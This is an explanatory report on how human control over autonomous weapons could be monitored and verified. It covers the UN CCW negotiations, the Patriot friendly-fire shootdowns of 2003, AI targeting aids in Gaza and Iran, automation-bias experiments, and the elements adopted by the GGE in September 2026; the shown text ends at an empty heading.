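# Monitoring and regular review of human control over autonomous weapons: treaty proposals, institutions and verification

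## What human control means and what there is to monitor

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The usual term in United Nations documents is lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. Governments have argued since 2014 over how much control people must keep over such weapons, though hardly any say that human control is unnecessary. Monitoring human control means finding out whether the control a state promises exists in its armed forces, and whether it still exists after the software, tactics or staffing has changed. As of December 2026, no international body has this task.

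Most of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself contains general provisions. The restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which states join separately. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Many states want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

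The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. It grew out of informal expert meetings, whose mandate the parties agreed in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE has met since 2017 and is open to every party. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also takes part. Its humanitarian mandate is to prevent suffering in war by promoting and strengthening international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Before the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to adopt the draft elements and to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. The ICRC has no vote in the talks and no power to inspect a state's weapons.

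### Two weapons, and what their users no longer decide

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun such as the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. A missile arrives too fast for a sailor to aim by hand, so the crew switches the gun to an automatic mode. The gun then fires when its radar detects an object with the speed and course of an attacking missile. A crew member watches and can break off the engagement. The gun is fixed to the ship, and few civilians are usually near its line of fire.

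A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it dives onto a target. In many models a person picks the target, but some can pick it themselves. Suppose a commander sends a munition that can pick its own targets to search a road for troop carriers. It compares each object its sensors detect with a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of that type of vehicle, and strikes if they match. Civilian trucks may use the same road. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes a nearly identical case, in which activating the weapon is an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful, if the user could reasonably foresee that civilian vehicles in the area would trigger strikes.

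In both cases a person decides to switch the weapon on. According to the ICRC, the weapon then determines which particular object is struck, and exactly when and where. The user probably will not know these things beforehand, or who else the strike will harm. This matters little for the ship's gun, because few outcomes are possible and most are harmless to civilians, but it matters a great deal for the munition over the road. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The ICRC concludes that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge all of this at activation, for every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period, which means that much of the evidence of control dates from before the weapon fires.

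Autonomous weapons are a wider category than "AI weapons". The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and software that only advises a human on targets. The limits of the category are also uncertain. The GGE's agreed wording covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that in a military network, the sensor that finds the target and the computer that validates it may change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. This makes it harder to list what should be inspected.

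### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. British ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be lawful. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to this gap. It argued that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked instead for control over each individual attack. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects; a person must start the attack by a positive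 action; and those responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, attribute part of the success of the phrase "meaningful human control" to its "constructive ambiguity", which let governments endorse it without having settled what it required. Other governments preferred their own terms. A 2012 United States directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* describes the later British formula, "context-appropriate human involvement". At a GGE session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Australia rejected "meaningful human control" as vague but accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. South Korea wanted "context-appropriate" removed, while Sweden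 thought the compromise captured both the need for meaningful control and the need to adapt it to circumstances. In a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), a group of states saw "growing convergence" on the compromise wording, but the GGE changed it again in September 2026.

The choice of term matters more for checking compliance than it may for negotiating. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* quotes Article 36 as saying that "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement or involvement are names for the same or similar concepts. But the evidence needed to show compliance differs with the term. A state can prove "involvement" with a staffing chart, since a person anywhere in the process is involved. "Judgement" happens in a commander's head, so the evidence for it is indirect. "Control" implies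 that the person can change what the weapon does, which testers can check.

What there is to monitor depends on what humans are required to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people use "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over individual attacks. Monitoring a rule about individual attacks requires a record of each attack, while a rule about weapon systems might need only a design file and a policy.

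Small deletions can have the same effect. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers instead to effects that users can adequately anticipate and control. An engineer can test for traceability, which depends on somebody keeping records. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether a commander "anticipated" an effect.

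Amoroso and Tamburrini would rather give up the search for one formula. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a human supervises with the power to abort.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human part after activation.

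The first two levels would be the default, and states would negotiate exceptions as "if-then" rules. A gun like Phalanx, which defends a crewed ship, could operate at level 4. Loitering, learning and swarming would count as reasons for more human control, and level 5 would never be acceptable. An inspector could check a weapon's operating modes against such a rule. But the level alone shows little about how much control a person has, because someone approving targets at level 3 may have anywhere from two seconds to two minutes to examine each one.

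### Four things to check

Human control is easier to examine when divided into the weapon's design, the limits on its mission, what the people in charge know and how much time they have, and the ability to stop the weapon. The December 2025 draft has provisions on all four but contains little detail on how anyone would check them.

Design covers what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, how often the weapon mistakes one object for another, and whether its behaviour can change after activation. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. To check the design, an outsider would need the definition of the target profile, test results from conditions like those of real use, the version of the software in service, and a list of changes since the tests. The list matters because, in the ICRC's view, a state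 must carry out a new legal review after any change that affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Governments and manufacturers guard this information most closely. Article 36 noted in 2013 that Britain did not publish its weapons reviews, and the 2025 draft makes the exchange of review practices voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

The limits on a mission are the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They are the easiest part to check, since three of them are numbers. The evidence is the order that authorised the mission, the settings that the crew entered, and the weapon's record of its positions, times and strikes. If the order allowed one hour and the record has a strike at minute 75, the limit was clearly breached. But comparing these records cannot establish whether the limits were tight enough. A commander could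 enter a whole province as the permitted area and stay within it. The ICRC warns that circumstances are more likely to change, and so overturn the original legal judgement, when the area is larger, the duration is longer or the surroundings are changeable, as in cities. To judge whether the limits were tight enough, an outsider would therefore also have to learn what the commander knew about civilians in the area.

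Whether the people in charge have enough knowledge and time is probably the hardest part to verify. Useful evidence includes training records, copies of what the operator's screen displayed, the number of weapons one person supervised at once, the seconds between an alert and a decision, and the share of proposed targets that operators rejected. None of these is conclusive. An operator who approves nearly everything within two seconds may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or the machine may be accurate and the targets obvious. To find out which, someone would have to run exercises with deliberate errors among the proposed targets and count how many the operators catch. The 2025 draft calls on states to provide training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, but it sets no minimum decision time and no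 limit on the number of weapons per operator.

A trial that outsiders can watch would give useful evidence of whether people can stop the weapon. The observers would measure the delay between the stop command and its effect, and compare it with the time between target selection and impact. If the weapon strikes two seconds after selecting a target, a stop command that takes four seconds to work would come too late. They would also want to know what the weapon does when an enemy jams its radio link, and how often crews have aborted real attacks. The draft is loose on this point because it says states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition with a timer and no radio link would therefore pass. The ICRC is stricter. It accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation only for weapons that do not let the user intervene,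 and it also wants a backup self-deactivation feature.

The four parts also compensate for one another, so an inspector who scored each part separately would misjudge both weapons. The crew of the ship's gun has only seconds to react. That would be alarming in a weapon that searched for vehicles, but it does less harm here because the gun has such a narrow range of targets.

### Monitoring, verification and review

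Monitoring, verification and periodic review are different activities, though their names are similar. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information on how states carry out a rule. Under the UN climate convention, for example, industrialised countries report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Verification means checking a state's claims against evidence that the state does not wholly control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do this by measuring nuclear material themselves and leaving seals and cameras in place. Periodic review is a scheduled assessment of how a rule is working and whether it needs changing. The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the British delegate described the next one as a chance to "assess the operation and status of the convention"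 (transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*).

For autonomous weapons, monitoring could be a yearly report from each state on software changes and operator training, while verification could be a trial of the stop command with foreign inspectors present. Monitoring depends on states reporting candidly. Verification requires access, and states are least willing to give access to weapons software and targeting data. Without results from either, a review conference has little to work with except national statements.

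### Consistency over time and between states

Suppose that in 2027 a navy assigns one operator to two loitering munitions, whose only permitted targets are radar stations. By 2030 an update has added vehicles to the target profile, and the same operator supervises ten munitions. The navy's policy and the wording of its annual declaration have not changed. This is inconsistency in one state over time. Incidents and experiments give reasons to expect such drift, and the ICRC already sees militaries widening the types of target and the situations in which they use autonomous weapons. Detecting drift requires a baseline and records kept in the same form from year to year. The standard for comparison can be the state's own, and even secret from other states, as long as the state does not change it.

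Comparing states is harder because they interpret the same words differently. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during consultations in 2025 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a Dutch approach that locates control at the planning stage, and find it too permissive. Article 36 wanted human control over every attack. At the September 2026 meeting, Russia said each state should decide its own forms and methods of control, while Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Two states could field the same munition with the same settings, and one could report in good faith that it was under human control while the other considered it unlawful.

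A treaty or some other common agreement would have to set shared units for measuring control, such as square kilometres, minutes, weapons per operator and seconds to abort. Even with shared units, a navy and an army may properly report very different figures if the right degree of control depends on context, and the inspector would have to decide whether context explains the difference.

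## How human control weakens in use: incidents and experiments

A test or legal review before deployment examines a weapon with the crew, targets and surroundings it has at the time, all of which can change while the weapon stays in service. The American Patriot air defence missile had been in service for 19 years when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. By then the US Army was using it in a mode that the Army's early guidance had ruled out, against a new type of target, and with crews who received less training. Official inquiries published summaries of what went wrong, so the case is better documented than most from more recent wars.

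### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies what the radar detects, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace, where the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

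In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were some reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns. The Army came to rely on the mode, cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, warned against automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, so he has a stake in this account, but the official inquiries support him on the main points.

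The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into how a Patriot crew came to fire on a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without warning the airmen. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement.

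The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms and the weapons Iraq actually had. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. These conditions left human control weak, even though a person considered and approved the attack. The ministry's summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes the crew as deciding to launch and then launching.

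Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. In Hawley's account, this safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

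An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. For someone monitoring human control, the more useful fact is that the standby rule had added a human check on paper, but the order and the mode setting together amounted to a launch command. The officer either did not know this or had forgotten it.

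The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that operators had been trained to trust the software. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody. Trials before deployment would have little chance of finding a failure that rare. The board often had too little data to establish exact causes, which is a reason to record each attack.

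Tighter human control made Patriot less effective as a missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board rated its missile defence a substantial success. After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force stopped the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but Hawley notes that this procedure is often too slow against ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of the war.

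American rules already required "positive human control" over such weapons. In Hawley's experience, nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and officials thought even "a warm body at the system's control station" met the requirement. The Army has since added checks to the chain of command and false alarms to the training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

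### Approving targets that a computer suggests

The best-known recent evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza and concerns decision aids. Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects for intelligence analysts to examine, while Lavender cross-references intelligence about people. Neither fires anything, so neither is an autonomous weapon. But a person has to approve their suggestions, and that approval can become a formality, just as it can with a weapon that needs a person's permission to fire.

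In April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call published an account of the Lavender targeting system, based on unnamed intelligence sources (Fortune, 2024). According to one source, personnel normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). They did this despite knowing that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Ynetnews, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the intelligence unit had checked a random sample and put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, after which the military approved its extensive use.

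If these numbers are right, about 1,000 of every 10,000 names were mistakes, and checking a person's sex would have caught few of them. Random sampling is a sound way to estimate an error rate, but the estimate goes out of date when the intelligence data change or when commanders lower the threshold for marking somebody as a fighter. A general approval based on one sample therefore has the same weakness as a weapon test that nobody repeats.

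The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes three human decisions: an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The military also requires an assessment of the expected harm to civilians for each strike and does not allow either tool to be the sole basis for a target.

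The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes what its procedures require, while the unnamed sources describe what they say people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. Staff could also have spent twenty seconds on one step and longer on another. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the responsibility lies with those commanders, but this does not strengthen the check on each target.

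*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. The military's statement gives no figures for the time spent per target or the share of suggestions analysts reject. Time-stamped records from each of the three steps would settle much of the dispute.

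The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a decision aid that helps to identify targets. It brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States to attack thousands of targets in a short period. Before that war, 20 people in an American corps had used Maven to match a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Ukraine's decision aids Delta, GisArta and Kropyva combine sensor data from the battlefield and make recommendations. These descriptions establish that fewer people handle more targets, but they do not show how well those people check the targets, because they include no error rates or rejection rates.

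Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that the number of targets AI can generate is dangerous even if every target is lawful. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy forces but does not oblige them to, and armies have often held back because they could not find or attack every target. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year and a computer that generates 50 a day. He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such tools. His example also matters for human control, because 50 targets a day is about 18,000 a year, and a staff of the same size would have less than 1% of the previous time for each one.

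### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their visible features and practised on five images. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

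Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds.

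These figures count switches to correct advice as well as switches to wrong advice, so they measure reliance on the machine, which may or may not be excessive. On average, the participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9%. These percentages are of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they received it. Using a statistical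 model, the researchers estimated that rate at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

Military training and lessons on AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the comparison group, and the statistical model adjusts for that. It cannot adjust as well for the three years between the two surveys or for the cadets' response rate, which was below 50%.

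Rejecting correct advice was apparently far more common, at 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures deserve less weight because they treat any failure to change an answer as a rejection, and Kahn and colleagues concede that a participant may simply have been confident. The cadets' total of 516 trials is also almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (about 44% of 1,180), so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

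Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the machine than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The result counts against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to whatever a computer recommends. But willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to notice a mistake, so soldiers who generally distrust a machine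 may still miss a case in which it is wrong.

Experiments can show much better than battlefield records whether advice caused a change of mind, because the researchers know the right answers and assign the advice at random. But the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while a Patriot crew may sit through what an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The advice in the survey was also often wrong, and a machine that is rarely wrong may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the advice is often wrong may therefore understate the danger in service. The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, in which the operator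 does nothing because the machine raises no alarm.

Participants in the aircraft task and the replica are not under real orders. One Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews spoke of constant pressure to provide more targets, and the Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible are at fault. An experiment on individual operators in such a force could find no bias even though human control was poor.

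### Indicators of weakening control

Someone monitoring a force from year to year would need measurements that can show a change in human control before an accident happens. Decision time is probably the easiest to record. If the time per target fell from two minutes to 20 seconds, with the same staff and the same type of target, the force should have to explain why. The explanation may be innocent, since operators work faster with experience and a colleague may have done the checking at an earlier step. More time does not guarantee better control, as the Patriot crew had about a minute and still shot down the Tornado. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of one minute may consist of a few long examinations and hundreds of approvals within two seconds. If commanders set a compulsory minimum time, operators could comply by leaving the file open on the screen.

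The override rate, meaning the share of the machine's proposals that operators reject, is harder to interpret. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 proposed targets and never reject a correct one. In the first unit the machine is wrong 20 times and the operators catch 18 of the errors. In the second it is wrong 100 times and the operators also catch 18. Both units report an override rate of 1.8%, but the first misses two errors and the second misses 82. To tell them apart, a monitor needs to know how often the machine is wrong, which requires checking a fresh random sample of its proposals at regular intervals. A force should not treat a high override rate as a success either, because operators can reject correct results. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian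 and the crew rejected that result.

Exercises with planted false targets avoid part of this difficulty, because the testers know which proposals are wrong. But detecting a change since last year takes a fairly large test. If operators caught 90% of false targets last year and catch 80% now, a test with 20 false targets would average 18 catches last year and 16 now, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 false targets, the averages would be 180 and 160, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

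Planted targets also have weaknesses. Testers need a training system, since a false target on a live network could lead to a real strike. Crews who know they are in an exercise will be more alert than usual and can learn to recognise the standard tricks. Hawley's observation about tests that went off-script suggests that testers should keep inventing new errors, though this makes results harder to compare from year to year.

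The number of engagements per operator would show the kind of change that Maven made possible, with a small staff doing the work of a large one. It would have been useless for Patriot, because American units carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, including the two shootdowns. The hard part of the crews' work was picking out a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights. A better measure would include the number of objects on the screen and the number of weapons each person supervises. It would also need a fixed definition of "operator", because a force could improve its ratio on paper by counting supervisors and technicians.

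Changes in a weapon's mode, permitted area or target types are perhaps the best early warning of weakening control. The Army's move to automatic mode came 12 years before the shootdowns, and a log of mode settings would have recorded it. Such a log could also cover changes to target profiles, some of which would require a new legal assessment anyway. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Reviewers could use this practice as a baseline. A wider area does not always mean weaker control, since it may be empty desert or sea. It is more dangerous to assume that control is unchanged because the settings are. A weapon's surroundings can change while its settings stay the same, as when Patriot, with its broad criteria for identifying missiles, was used in airspace full of friendly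 jets. The log would therefore also have to include friendly and civilian traffic in the area.

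## The United Nations text of 2026 and the mandate for 2027 and 2028

A log of mode settings is useful to an outside monitor only if a rule obliges the state to keep it and show it to others. The closest thing to an international rule on human control of autonomous weapons is the non-binding "set of elements" that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026. The elements describe measures that would leave evidence, such as limits on a mission, but they apparently contain no duty to report to other states, admit inspectors or hold periodic reviews.

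The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. UNODA (2026) lists the later stages: rolling texts of December 2025 and June 2026, draft reports of 7 July and 3 September, and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The December text contains detailed provisions on control, but its wording is not final. Statements by the chair, governments and campaigners in September show where the adopted elements differ from it, but often don't give the exact new wording.

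There is little public record of the last round of bargaining. Robert in den Bosch moved the paragraphs on control to an informal session on the evening of 3 September, and the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) dates the final agreement to the night of 4 September. The following week, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording.

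### Which weapons the text covers

Shortly before adoption, in den Bosch read out how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals to make purpose the test but had not adopted them. So a state could not take a munition whose software can pick targets out of the category by saying it bought the munition for use with a human picking them. This helps a monitor, because engineers can examine a weapon's capabilities in peacetime.

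The group also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If a commander sends a munition against four tanks that a drone has just filmed beside a bridge, the attack apparently falls outside the description. If the commander instead tells the munition to look for tanks in the valley, the attack falls inside it, because the weapon determines which objects to strike. To tell the two attacks apart, a monitor would need the mission order, which a state at war is unlikely to hand over.

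### The provisions on control and the evidence for each

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS has five provisions that a monitor could turn into questions for a state.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Evidence that would show compliance | Who holds the evidence | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The mission order, the settings the crew entered, and the weapon's log of positions, times and strikes | The armed force, perhaps with the manufacturer's help to decode the log | The chair's compromise wording omitted the number of engagements, and several states asked for it back |
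| No significant change of mission parameters by the weapon without a human | Copies of the parameters at launch and at each strike, and the name of whoever approved a change | The armed force and the manufacturer | The subject was still under discussion hours before adoption, and France later called it unresolved |
| Deactivation in time, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Trials of the stop command and of any timer | Test ranges and the manufacturer | The United States and China proposed looser wording |
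| Review of modifications that significantly affect targeting | A list of software and hardware changes, with the legal review of each | Defence ministry lawyers and the manufacturer | France and the United States said the issue remained open |
| Internal investigation of incidents that may involve violations of IHL | A register of incidents, the investigation files and the action taken | Commanders, military police and prosecutors | The chair cut back the wording on accountability |

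The state or its supplier holds nearly all of this evidence. An outsider could sometimes learn from satellite images or people on the ground where and when a strike landed, but not what area the commander had authorised. Without access to such evidence, monitoring would consist mostly of asking states about their own conduct.

The text sets no numerical values for the limits on a mission. The ICRC argued for keeping the limits because a rule with no maximum area or time leaves armed forces plenty of room. China still found the limits on duration and area too restrictive. In the final week's debate, which the United Nations also transcribed, China asked to keep only the limit on types of target. It thought legality depended on principles such as distinction, which forces can satisfy in different ways in different battles.

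A limit on the number of engagements would be easy to check against the log. Norway also defended it on military grounds, arguing that a weapon is more likely to act as its commander intended if it needs a new authorisation after a set number of engagements. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted the reference restored. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and others considered the phrase redundant because "scale of operation" already covered it. It is unclear from the public debate whether the reference was restored before adoption.

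The ICRC also asked for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A match with the target profile would then be better evidence that the target is lawful, because a tank is a lawful target wherever the weapon finds it. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians in the afternoon, and it would match the profile both times.

The rule on mission parameters is meant to stop a weapon from widening its own task, for example by staying two hours when its crew allowed one. A monitor could check this by comparing the settings at launch with those at each strike. The chair's last public draft required human approval for "material" changes, which leaves room for dispute about small ones. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system, because if any human may approve a change, the weapon could send its request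 to an employee of the manufacturer.

Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people set in advance. The engineering point is reasonable, but the wording would make compliance harder to check, because a log can show that no human approved a change but not whether the change was lawful. Türkiye stated that the rule does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised, including self-protection and navigation. After adoption, France named limits on parameter changes among the elements missing from the report, so if any such clause survived, France did not consider it sufficient.

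The deactivation provision raised similar difficulties. The United States objected to "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. It suggested a duty to neutralise or deactivate the weapon, as far as feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose, wording close to that of the CCW's own protocol on mines. China wanted states to build in such capabilities "as needed" during development. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. A trial could establish where that point lies, and it is one of the few checks that would not require access to real operations. But if states must do only what is feasible, an inspector who finds that a weapon responds slowly to a stop command would also have to show that the state could have made it respond faster.

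The failure to agree on modifications matters most for detecting drift. The December draft included a provision that states should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A week after adoption, the American delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed". The adopted text keeps general language on legal reviews, and some states will treat a heavily modified weapon as a new one. But a state that reviews a weapon once, before it enters service, may now consider its task finished, even if later updates add new types of target.

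Of the five provisions, only the one on investigating incidents uses the word "reporting", and it means reporting within the state. The draft would not have required anyone to tell other governments what an investigation found. The provision also applied only to incidents that may involve violations of IHL. An ordinary friendly-fire accident is not normally such a violation, so the provision might never have applied to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed allied airmen and are the best-documented failure of human control. In den Bosch said on 3 September that he had reduced one of the accountability paragraphs, apparently this one, to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

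### Traceable effects and operators who understand the weapon

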